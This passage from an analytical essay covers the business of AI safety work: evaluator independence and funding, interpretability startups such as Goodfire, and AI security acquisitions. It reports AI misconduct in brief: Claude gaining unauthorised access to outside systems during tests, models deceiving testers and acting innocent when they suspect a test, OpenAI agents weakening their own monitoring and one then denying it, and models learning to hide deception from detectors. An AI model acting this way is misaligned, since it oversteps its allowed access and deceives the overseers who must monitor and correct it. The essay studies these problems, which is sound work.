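In November, METR published two assessments that drew on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from this assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR now knows far more than it did in October, but it can show readers less of the evidence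 behind its conclusions.

Apollo Research, a British group, tests whether models scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It began in 2023 on donations, under the legal umbrella of the charity Rethink Priorities. When it tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, it could not read the model's private reasoning. It could read the reasoning of later models for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI. That access helps because a model can give an innocent answer after reasoning that it is probably being tested. Joint research also gives a tester a stake in the method it helps develop, which METR avoids when it only reviews a laboratory's claims.

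METR is a charity with no shares to sell, so venture investors can't have neglected it. Weak demand is a better explanation because most of the benefit of its work goes to the public, although we can't know how much laboratories would have paid, since METR refuses their money. In-house work is also part of the explanation, because Anthropic wrote the risk report itself and METR only reviewed it, but in-house work can't replace an independent check.

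Funding still limits how much testing METR can do. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising constrained recruitment to some degree, given how much AI companies pay. More donations would therefore probably lead to more testing, even if no AI company wanted it. This shortage resembles investor neglect, except that donors would have to provide the missing money.

### Who pays the tester

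Anderson's warning about vendors who choose and pay their own evaluators applies to all of this work, and an experiment in another field supports it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

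Refusing fees doesn't remove every financial tie. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donors had no editorial control, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations. But a nonprofit that gets almost a third of its income from one company's staff could lose that income if it angers them. METR's founder once wrote that METR was also open to such gifts within limits, but its current rule doesn't allow them.

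In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR discloses that it works in a building that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. The last point is the most serious, because METR could hire more people or move offices, but it can't force a laboratory to give it access.

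Ownership creates similar problems. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates, but an investor could still own shares in both. Lightspeed Venture Partners, for example, led a $3.5 billion funding round for Anthropic in 2025 and has also invested in LMArena, which ranks Anthropic's models against their competitors. Lightspeed has far more money at stake in Anthropic's success than in the accuracy of a ranking, though that doesn't mean it has tried to influence one.

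When an AI laboratory takes over an evaluation company, the company's other customers can lose the service. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and much of the team of Humanloop, a London company that sold evaluation software. Humanloop closed its platform the following month.

### When reputation keeps a tester honest

Testers can reply that their reputation is all they have to sell. A company that approves a bad product for one client may lose the trust of every other client. This is a good reason to be honest if

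chance of exposure × value of future business > gain from a lenient report

Suppose a lenient report would win a tester a $2 million contract, but being exposed would cost it $20 million in future business. Leniency then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above 10%. For quality tests, the chance is probably above that, because a chatbot that passed its tests and then gives customers wrong answers will embarrass the tester within weeks.

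For catastrophic risks, by contrast, leniency would be profitable because events are unlikely to expose it soon. If a tester reports that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year when the true figure is 1%, there is only a 5% chance that a disaster will expose the error within five years. Another tester might expose it sooner, but that is difficult too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make precise safety claims that outsiders could disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

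Some testers have reported unfavourable findings without losing access. In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. Apollo's joint study with OpenAI appeared four months later. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for presenting inadequate evidence, including a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic gave METR wider access a few months later. These laboratories may value testers more if they are willing to criticise, because their approval is then more credible. But these examples all come from laboratories that chose to invite testers in, so they are weak evidence about laboratories that didn't.

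Testers can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It discovered the transcripts containing the fourth while collecting material to share with METR.

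## Case study: interpretability companies

A test can show that an agent deleted another team's file, but not whether the agent misread its instructions or knowingly disobeyed them. Interpretability companies try to find out by examining the model's internal calculations. An earlier group of startups sold explanations of much simpler models, and their experience gives some idea of what customers will pay.

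### What became of explainable AI

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, so a bank can't easily use a model whose scores nobody can explain. A common way to explain a score, the Shapley value, divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one woman's at 30%. Her low income alone would raise the estimate to 14%, and her missed payments alone would raise it to 22%. Income therefore adds 4 points if it is counted first and 8 if it is counted second, an average of 6. Missed payments add 12 or 16, an average of 14. Together they account for the 20-point difference, and the bank can tell her that the missed payments mattered most.

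The Californian startup Fiddler AI announced in 2019 that it had raised $10.2 million to make AI "explainable in every enterprise". Its early partners included Hired, a recruiting company. Two years later it raised $32 million more. According to *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup* (Vanian, 2021), investors were betting that its founder could build a big business on tools he had developed at Facebook.

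By the end of 2024, Fiddler AI was describing its business as "observability" and safety. When it raised another $30 million in January 2026, it promised a "neutral control plane" for systems that include AI agents (Fiddler AI, *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Deliver the First Control Plane*, 2026). In November, the security vendor CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler and another startup, Dreadnode, for a reported $495 million. Fiddler accounts for $396 million of that, about four-fifths, according to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Fiddler's software now tests agents before launch, traces a bad output to the step that caused it, and blocks harmful prompts and answers.

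At that price, a 15% stake would return about $59 million, which is more than an entire $50 million fund but only 12% of a $500 million fund. Explanation remains as one feature of a security product. CrowdStrike (2026) aims to let customers see what an agent did, understand why, and prove that it stayed within its task.

Part of the reason may be technical. If a chatbot invents a clause while summarising a 3,000-word contract, a Shapley value for each word does little to explain why. The market may also have been smaller than its promoters thought. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, put the explainable AI market at about $10 billion in 2025, though that estimate probably includes a lot of software that does other things as well. Fiddler's price after seven years in the field is 4% of that figure.

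### Eric Ho's forum post and Goodfire's first product

Goodfire, the best-funded of the newer companies, grew out of a worry about catastrophic risk. Its co-founder Eric Ho previously built RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million. In December 2023, he posted *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* on the forum LessWrong under the name Eric. In it, he described 11 kinds of company that might make AI safer and argued that many could raise venture capital.

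Ho based his case on a forecast that risk and compliance would take a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all AI spending, which he guessed by comparison with finance and cybersecurity. If customers spent $100 billion on AI, that would be roughly $5 billion to $9 billion. Even if the forecast is right, startups could receive little of this money, because the total includes what companies spend on their own staff.

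Ho was cautious about interpretability software, which he thought was at an early stage. He expected it to be open source, with customers paying for support, and thought regulators might eventually require it. In a reply, a member of Apollo Research warned that the pressures toward profit were "much more tangible" than those toward safety. For example, an evaluator might start by testing the most dangerous models, then find that companies with ordinary models paid better. Ho agreed that the business model was critical.

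Ho founded Goodfire in June 2024 with Daniel Balsam, a former RippleMatch colleague, and Tom McGrath, who had co-founded Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Lightspeed led a $7 million seed round that August. Work-Bench, another early investor, had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch. It discussed possible directions with him in the earliest days. This fits the survey in which venture capitalists ranked the team above the product.

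Goodfire's first product, Ember, worked on open models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. They are hard to interpret because one number can contribute to several unrelated concepts. Goodfire recorded Llama's activations and used them to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to sarcasm and another to requests for code. Contrary Research describes a demonstration in which Goodfire suppressed the features for celebrities, and the model called Brad Pitt "a human who designs and creates things".

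At Ember's prices, it would have been hard to build a large business this way. In August 2025, Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the larger Llama model and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran Ember at the limit all year would have paid about $50,000, so $10 million in annual revenue would have required 200 such customers. Some customers may have negotiated higher limits, but investors hoping for a billion-dollar exit needed Goodfire to sell something more valuable.

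### From inspecting models to designing them

Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, and Anthropic took part. Contrary Research reports that the round valued the company at $200 million and was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million round at a $1.25 billion valuation, more than six times the earlier one.

The table compares Goodfire's descriptions of its purpose from an old home page (*Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*), a mission statement it published soon afterwards, and its announcements of the two rounds (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

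| Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | "Solve the technical alignment problem", mainly by understanding how AI systems work internally |
| Early 2025 | Understand and "thoughtfully design" superintelligent AI, and bring scientific progress |
| April 2025 | Make neural networks easy to "understand, design, and fix from the inside out" |
| February 2026 | Design models intentionally, and extract scientific discoveries from them |

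Goodfire's wording changed less abruptly than one might expect from its funding. The company was already writing about design and science in early 2025, and its earlier product, Ember, let users edit a model as well as inspect it. The main change in 2026 was that Goodfire began to put more effort into training, so that developers could shape what a model learns instead of correcting it afterwards. Its newer product, Silico, is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own models, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

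Ember's early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which tests models for weaknesses. Goodfire later named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that built a model of DNA, as partners. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Balsam and McGrath, credits the company with a "first wave of blue-chip customers". Goodfire gave no revenue figure when it announced either round, and its partners are not necessarily paying customers.

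One of the first customers was Prima Mente, whose model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that Goodfire's researchers found the model was relying mainly on the fragments' length, which earlier research had not linked to the disease. Medical companies have an obvious reason to pay for findings like this, which can give them new tests to develop. But such findings do little to show whether a chatbot is deceiving its users, and New Market Pitch's list still counts the whole February round as safety funding.

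### Whether investors changed the research

Late-stage investors in the survey of venture capitalists wanted 3.2 times their money on average. To earn that return, investors who bought Goodfire shares at a $1.25 billion valuation would need the company to be worth $4 billion, or more if later rounds diluted their stakes. If the company were valued at ten times its revenue, it would need annual sales of $400 million. A handful of AI laboratories would probably not spend that much on outside interpretability work, but drug companies, banks and everyone else who trains models might.

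In *Goodfire*, Glein, Tu and Sirenko, partners at the investor DFJ Growth, make a case for the company that includes safety but is broader. They call Goodfire's product a "control layer" and write that humanity cannot control what it does not understand. Their evidence that customers benefit comes from the product's results in life sciences and financial services rather than from safety.

This doesn't show that investors changed Goodfire's direction. McGrath's interest in learning from models is older than the company. He had already helped extract new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and teach them to a grandmaster. He also has technical reasons for wanting to intervene in training. In an essay for Goodfire, he compares current methods to steering a speeding bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. Goodfire has kept publishing safety research since the 2026 round, including a June paper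 on detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

Investors may have had more influence through their choice of company. According to Contrary Research, Tilde, which also sells interpretability tools, had raised $8 million by August 2025, and Wisent, which builds guardrails from models' activations, had raised no more than £500,000. If investors put most of their money into the company with the largest potential market, the most researchers will work on that company's approach, even if its board never discusses research.

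A company valued on its scientific promise may also attract more attention than its results justify, and few investors could settle a dispute about those results for themselves. In a 2026 post, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued that neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had believed. He had re-examined a neuron that responded to both cars and cats in an old image-recognition model, and concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that some researchers were enthusiastic and others strongly critical. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

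### When the same methods make models more capable

Goodfire reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations, or invented statements, by using interpretability during training. A more truthful model is safer in some ways and is also a better product. Contrary Research suggests that Goodfire could also identify which training data improve a model. If that cut the computing needed for a given result by 20%, a laboratory could save the money or use it to train a more powerful model. Laboratories in a race would probably train the more powerful model, and people outside those laboratories would bear some of the added risk.

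Eric Ho accepted this trade-off before he founded Goodfire. He wrote that it is hard to advance safety without also advancing capabilities, and that advancing both is better than advancing capabilities alone. This is a reasonable defence of work to reduce hallucinations, since a hospital can't safely use a model that makes up drug doses. The argument is weaker for methods that mostly make training cheaper, because laboratories already have a strong incentive to find them.

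Ember's users could strengthen or weaken the features associated with refusing harmful requests. Weakening them makes a model more likely to comply, which helps people looking for flaws but also anyone who wants the harmful answer.

Many safety researchers are more worried about using interpretability as a training signal, because a model could learn to hide deception from the tool meant to expose it. Suppose a detector reads a model's activations and catches 80 of its 100 false statements. A developer then trains the model to avoid setting off the detector, after which the model makes 60 false statements and the detector catches 12. Detections have fallen by 85%, but false statements have fallen by only 40%, and the detector now misses four-fifths of those that remain.

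These numbers are illustrative, and a developer could check the statements independently to see whether the model had really improved. McGrath's essay discusses how to develop such training responsibly. Outside researchers disagree about how much of Goodfire's paid work depends on this training. The projects with Prima Mente and the Arc Institute studied what models had already learned, so they don't raise this problem.

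### Free research and closed models

Resect AI, which launched in September 2026 with $25 million, sells a narrower product. According to GeekWire, its technology monitors a language model's internal workings as the model writes and intervenes before it makes something up. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) reports that the company calls this an "accountability layer" for businesses. It is in effect a guardrail that reads activations as well as text. Resect raised a sixth as much as Goodfire did in February, but more than all the companies New Market Pitch classed as guardrail makers raised in 2025. Customers with no interest in neural networks can understand the benefit, such as a law firm that has cited an invented case in court.

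Resect is building on open-source technology, so some customers could do part of the work themselves. Goodfire has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have employed interpretability researchers and published some of their work, and the nonprofit EleutherAI gives away software. If a company's own engineer could answer a question about its model in two months for $30,000 using free tools, a startup that charges $100,000 for the same answer would have to be much faster or more reliable.

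Free research also helps startups, and Goodfire's founders built on published methods. According to Glein and colleagues, the company has hired people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research. Some of the venture money therefore went to moving scarce researchers from one employer to another, and the total amount of interpretability research may have grown by less than the company did. Nonprofits also use Goodfire's tools, which more than 200 researchers in 15 countries tried at a hackathon in November 2024, but groups that depend on donations can't supply the revenue investors need.

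Outside help still has value for laboratories that do interpretability work in-house. Contrary Research reports that several developers of leading models used Ember in their own evaluations, though it doesn't name them. Anthropic had its own team when it invested in Goodfire, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a model's internal calculations, "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic might benefit from Goodfire's discoveries even without becoming a customer. But a rival laboratory might hesitate to give a startup that Anthropic partly owns access to its models.

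Lack of access to models limits interpretability companies more than competition does. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers, called activations, for every token, or about 655,000 in total. Goodfire can record these because Meta published the model. A bank that uses Claude or GPT over the internet receives only text, and laboratories have good reasons to withhold the activations, which could help competitors copy their models. Braintrust can test a chatbot from its answers alone, but Goodfire and Resect need either the laboratory's cooperation or a customer with its own copy of a model. This requirement excludes many of the businesses that might want an explanation of a model's behavior.

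The restriction also makes it harder to judge the science. Goodfire reported in 2026 that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether such methods apply to models whose designs laboratories keep secret, though the writer thinks at least some of the methods probably do.

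A laboratory can remove this obstacle by buying the startup. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, as OpenAI staff tried to understand how their own AI had caused security breaches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

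A price of $5 billion would be four times Goodfire's February valuation and would give its newest investors, within about a year, the return they typically want. A sale at that price would also mean that a costly failure had created demand that ordinary sales had not, as the weak-demand explanation predicts. OpenAI has employed interpretability researchers for years, so its interest suggests that in-house teams don't meet all of a laboratory's needs. But if OpenAI bought Goodfire, the startup would become an in-house team, and Anthropic and Google would have little reason to let it examine their models.

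## Case study: AI security companies and their acquirers

AI security startups have mostly sold themselves to established security vendors, which want to sell the product to as many customers as possible. An AI laboratory that buys an interpretability startup, by contrast, may keep the technology for itself. Five of the sales to security vendors, all from the second half of 2025, had a combined price of about $1.4 billion. Venture investors put less than half that amount into all the safety startups on New Market Pitch's list that year.

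Prompt Security watches how a company's employees use AI tools and stops them from pasting in confidential data. CalypsoAI builds what it calls an "inference perimeter", a layer around a model that blocks data theft and planted instructions. Protect AI scans models for weaknesses before a company deploys them and monitors them once they are in use.

### A buyer with a budget

Most large organisations have a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting their data and computer systems. The CISO already has a budget, contracts with security vendors and staff who investigate alerts, so a startup that sells guardrails to banks can pitch to the CISO. One that sells interpretability tools might have to approach the data scientists, the lawyers and the head of risk, and find that none of them has money set aside for it.

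The losses also fall on the buyer. Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor* cites IBM's estimate that a breach involving "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without approval) costs $4.63 million, which is $670,000 more than a standard breach. If a company has a 5% chance of such a breach each year, its expected loss is $231,500. A tool that halves the chance is worth about $116,000 a year, so the CISO can justify paying $60,000 for it. IBM sells security products, so its estimate may be high, but even if the loss were half as large, the tool would save about $58,000 a year, nearly its full price.

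Security departments can also cope with imperfect guardrails. Check Point (2025), the Israeli security vendor that bought Lakera, reports that Lakera's guardrail detects more than 98% of attacks and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless messages. If a company's AI systems handled a million messages, of which 100 were attacks, a guardrail with those rates would catch 98 attacks and flag about 5,000 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in 52 would be real. Security staff sort through such alarms every day, but a small team that has just launched its first chatbot would probably switch the guardrail off.

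Sellers clearly market to chief information security officers (CISOs). ChannelDrive's *SentinelOne to Acquire Prompt Security to Advance GenAI Security* names CISOs and IT leaders as the intended users of Prompt Security's features. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI, it quoted the CISO of TELUS Digital as an early customer of its own AI security platform. This publicity doesn't show how much CISOs spend.

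Funding figures give the explanation some independent support. In the deals New Market Pitch lists from early 2025 to March 2026, AI security platforms raised $374 million, or 46% of the total, and governance software raised $175 million. Companies have security and compliance departments, so both products have an obvious buyer. Excluding LMArena, evaluation and red-teaming companies have buyers who are harder to identify, and they raised about a tenth as much as the other two categories combined.

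However, an obvious buyer doesn't guarantee a large market. Software Strategies Blog used Crunchbase data to count 175 "AI security" startups that raised $8.5 billion in Series A, B and C rounds in 2024 and 2025. Only 13 of them, which raised $414 million, specialised in securing AI systems. Most of the money went to companies working on older problems, such as controlling access to networks and detecting intruders. Those 13 include one company that detects deepfakes and another that trains staff to recognise AI-generated attacks, neither of which protects an AI system.

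### What the acquirers paid

The table covers six acquisitions. Four of the prices come from the financial reports of the acquirers, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne (2025) and Check Point. A fifth comes from an announcement by F5, which sells software and equipment for running applications. Cisco did not disclose what it paid for Robust Intelligence, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*.

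| Startup and acquirer | Date | Money raised | Price | Price ÷ money raised | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, Cisco | October 2024 | $44 million, plus Cisco's investment | Undisclosed | – | Became the core of Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | – | $634.5 million | – | Joined the Prisma AIRS platform |
| Prompt Security, SentinelOne | September 2025 | $23 million | $159.3 million | 6.9 | Keeps its name; SentinelOne's fastest-growing product |
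| CalypsoAI, F5 | September 2025 | $43.2 million | $180 million | 4.2 | F5 planned to add it to its main platform |
| Pangea, CrowdStrike | September 2025 | – | $222.7 million | – | CrowdStrike planned to add it to its Falcon platform |
| Lakera, Check Point | Late 2025 | At least $20 million | About $190 million | At most 9.5 | Sold under Check Point's name |

Prompt Security had probably raised $23 million before SentinelOne acquired it, although Techzine's *SentinelOne strengthens AI protection with Prompt Security deal* gives that figure as the startup's valuation. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) relays a press estimate of $250 million to $300 million for the deal and describes this as more than ten times what investors had put in. That fits with $23 million being the amount raised, since $250 million is about 10.9 times as much.

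Press reports of acquisition prices were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than the acquirers' own figures. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) cites an estimate of about $500 million for Protect AI, but the buyer's accounts show $634.5 million. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives a price for Lakera more than 1.5 times Check Point's own figure.

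Pay for staff who stay may explain some of the gaps. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's employees replacement share awards worth $106.5 million, but counted only $27.1 million of that in the price because the rest was for future work. SentinelOne's accounts for an earlier purchase, PingSafe, list a price of $83.0 million and another $46.9 million for staff who stayed. If Prompt Security's staff received extra pay in the same proportion as PingSafe's, the total would be about $249 million, almost exactly the lower press estimate. This is only a guess, but the press estimate may include staff pay that the accounting price leaves out.

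The multiples in the table also overstate investors' returns, because founders and employees own part of the company. If outside investors owned 60% of CalypsoAI, they received $108 million on the $43.2 million they invested, or 2.5 times their money, seven years after the company began. Early-stage investors in Gompers and colleagues' survey wanted three times as much, although SiliconANGLE (2025) calls the sale a strong return. With the same 60% ownership, Prompt Security's investors would have made about 4.2 times their money in two years. Four of the five known prices were below $250 million, which is too little to matter much to a large fund.

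### What the acquirers got for their money

When one company buys another, the buyer's accountants put a value on assets such as software and customer relationships and record the rest of the price as goodwill. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, or 6% of the price, and gave no separate value for its customers. SentinelOne valued Prompt Security's technology at $20 million and its customer relationships at $1.6 million, or 1% of the price. It expected Prompt Security's technology to stay useful for two years, compared with five years for the technology of Observo, a data company it bought the same month. Both acquirers attributed the goodwill largely to the startups' staff and the expected benefits of combining the businesses.

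A low value for technology is common in security acquisitions. Technology made up 8% to 14% of the price of three other companies that CrowdStrike bought between March 2024 and September 2025. The low value of Pangea's and Prompt Security's customers is more informative, because it means the two companies probably had few large customers when their owners sold them. By comparison, customer relationships accounted for 41% of the $1.1 billion that Palo Alto Networks paid for part of IBM's QRadar security business in 2024. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne also reported that the purchases had no material effect on their results, and F5 expected the same of CalypsoAI.

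The acquirers were paying mostly for skilled people and for future sales to their existing customers, so these deals are weak evidence that customers were already buying a lot of AI security in 2025. A startup can be worth far more to an established vendor than it could earn by itself. Palo Alto Networks, for example, has more than 70,000 customers. If 2% of them paid $25,000 a year for AI security, the company would collect $35 million a year, while a startup would have to find those 1,400 customers one at a time.

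The deals suggest that investors have not neglected safety tools, at least of this kind, because investors funded these products before many customers had bought them. Some of those investors were companies with a strategic interest. Cisco had backed Robust Intelligence through its venture arm a couple of years before buying it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Washington Technology's *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI for $180M in AI security move* (2025) lists the venture arm of the defence company Lockheed Martin among CalypsoAI's investors.

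### Whether early sales help or narrow the field

A quick sale rewards founders, and the prospect of selling within a few years may persuade other people to start security companies when they would hesitate to spend a decade building an independent one. Prompt Security's founders sold after about two years. After Protect AI was sold, its chief executive, Ian Swanson, became a vice president in charge of the product that his company became part of.

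There is only weak evidence that the 2025 acquisitions attracted new companies. New Market Pitch lists five or six funding deals in each of the first three quarters of 2025 and 11 in the fourth, just after most of the acquisitions, but the number fell back to five in early 2026. Startups that raised money in the autumn had probably begun work before the acquisitions, which may therefore have helped them find investors without inspiring their founders. The number of AI security companies founded in 2026 would be better evidence.

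An acquisition can make a security product easier for customers to buy. Eric Moore, an executive at the technology contractor Leidos, welcomed the Protect AI deal because organisations could rely on "a single vendor" for scanning models, testing them and protecting them in use. Leidos was a partner of both companies, so he had reason to praise the deal, but many CISOs would probably agree. Each new supplier adds a contract, a set of alerts and a company that could suffer a breach.

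SentinelOne's results also suggest that joining a large vendor can help a product grow. In August 2026, the company reported that annual recurring revenue from its AI security products had tripled in a year, according to CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*. Prompt Security was SentinelOne's fastest-growing product, and Bell Canada had chosen it to secure its network. The tripled figure also includes Purple AI, an assistant for security analysts, so not all of the revenue comes from protecting AI systems. SentinelOne expects AI security revenue to pass $100 million a year eventually, so it is still below that level and makes up less than a tenth of the $1.2 billion the company expects to earn this year.

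The drawback is that the acquirer decides what the product becomes. Lakera's main products are now called Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security. CrowdStrike (2025) bought Pangea to extend Falcon, the platform its customers already use. A bank that wants to use Lakera's guardrail with another vendor's security platform may find they work together less well than before, since Check Point would prefer to sell the bank both.

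A tool's purpose can also narrow after an acquisition. Robust Intelligence had built a platform that automatically tested models for safety and security problems. Cisco now describes the startup as the core of Cisco AI Defense and Cisco Foundation AI, which serve its security business. A vendor that sells to CISOs has good reason to improve tests for leaked data, but less reason to improve tests for bad medical advice, which is someone else's responsibility in most companies.

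Research on killer acquisitions suggests that buyers with a similar product are the most likely to shut down the one they acquire. Check Point already sold GenAI Protect when it bought Lakera, but it kept Lakera's products and made the startup the base of its AI security research centre. Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS on the day it announced the Protect AI deal, then built Protect AI's technology into it. Both vendors seem to have wanted to add features quickly, which is a reason to keep an acquired product. That could change once the market stops growing and vendors have several guardrails to maintain.

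### Companies that stayed independent

Noma Security sells a platform that finds a company's AI agents, checks how they are set up and blocks harmful behaviour while they run. It had raised $132 million by late 2025, including a $100 million round that year. WitnessAI, which raised $58 million in early 2026, controls which data a company's employees and agents can send to AI systems and enforces the company's rules for using those systems. Aurascape raised $50 million in its first round to show companies which AI tools their employees use. Keycard raised $38 million to give each agent an identity and access only to what its task requires.

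Raising this much money makes an early sale less attractive. To match Prompt Security's multiple, Noma would have to sell for about $910 million, well above the price of Protect AI. Noma's investors have in effect bet that AI security will support a large independent company, or that acquirers will pay much more than they did in 2025.

An independent AI security company can promise to work equally well with every security vendor and every AI laboratory. That matters to a business whose engineers use Claude, whose call centre uses GPT and whose firewall comes from Cisco. But a large vendor has a familiar name and can add a guardrail to an existing contract at a low price, because it has already paid to win the customer.

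New Market Pitch thinks investors prefer broad platforms to narrow tools, and its figures fit that view. The ten security platforms on its list raised an average of $37 million, or about $30 million excluding Airia, which got $100 million from its own founder. The evaluation and red-teaming companies, excluding LMArena, averaged $7 million. Startups may therefore add features partly to look like platforms, whether or not customers have asked for them.

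### AI agents and the incidents of 2026

A planted instruction that might make a chatbot give a bad answer could make an agent send a payment or delete a database. Palo Alto Networks (2026) cites unauthorised actions, data exposure and uncontrolled costs as reasons for buying Portkey, a purchase it completed in May 2026. Portkey makes an AI gateway, a checkpoint that agents' requests pass through. For example, if an agent that handles travel bookings requests access to the payroll system, the gateway can identify the agent, check that payroll is not part of its job, refuse the request and record it.

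Palo Alto Networks bought Koi, which secures agents and the tools they connect to, earlier in the year. CrowdStrike's November deal for Fiddler AI and the attack-testing startup Dreadnode is part of the same wave of acquisitions. Fiddler's reported share of the price leaves about $99 million for Dreadnode, which had raised $14 million in early 2025.

Several events in 2026 gave customers new reasons to worry about agents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent gained access to an Australian government portal holding Medicare data. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two others, in which agents treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and one of the agents then denied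 having done so.

Attackers also began using agents more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

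The two kinds of incident should increase demand for different products. Companies worried about their own agents need gateways, permissions and monitoring, while those worried about criminals using agents mostly need ordinary security, such as timely software updates and strong passwords. The British agency found that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not a new kind of attack, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A rise in AI-assisted attacks could therefore increase a security vendor's sales without doing much for the makers of guardrails.

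The timing also limits how much the incidents can explain. The six acquisitions in the table came before any of the incidents. SentinelOne's AI security revenue had tripled by the end of July 2026, before the autumn attacks and before OpenAI had published most of its cases. When Palo Alto Networks reported results for the quarter that ended in April, it was already saying that advances in AI had made security more urgent. Its revenue grew 31% that quarter, but $388 million of that revenue came from two companies it had recently bought. Without them, growth would have been about 14%.

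CrowdStrike added a record $333 million of annual recurring revenue in one quarter of 2026, 51% more than a year earlier, but that figure covers all its products. Growing use of agents is the simplest explanation for the early demand for AI security, and the incidents probably increased that demand. Sales figures for guardrails and agent monitoring from the last quarter of 2026 would show how much.

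### Whether security spending reduces misalignment risk

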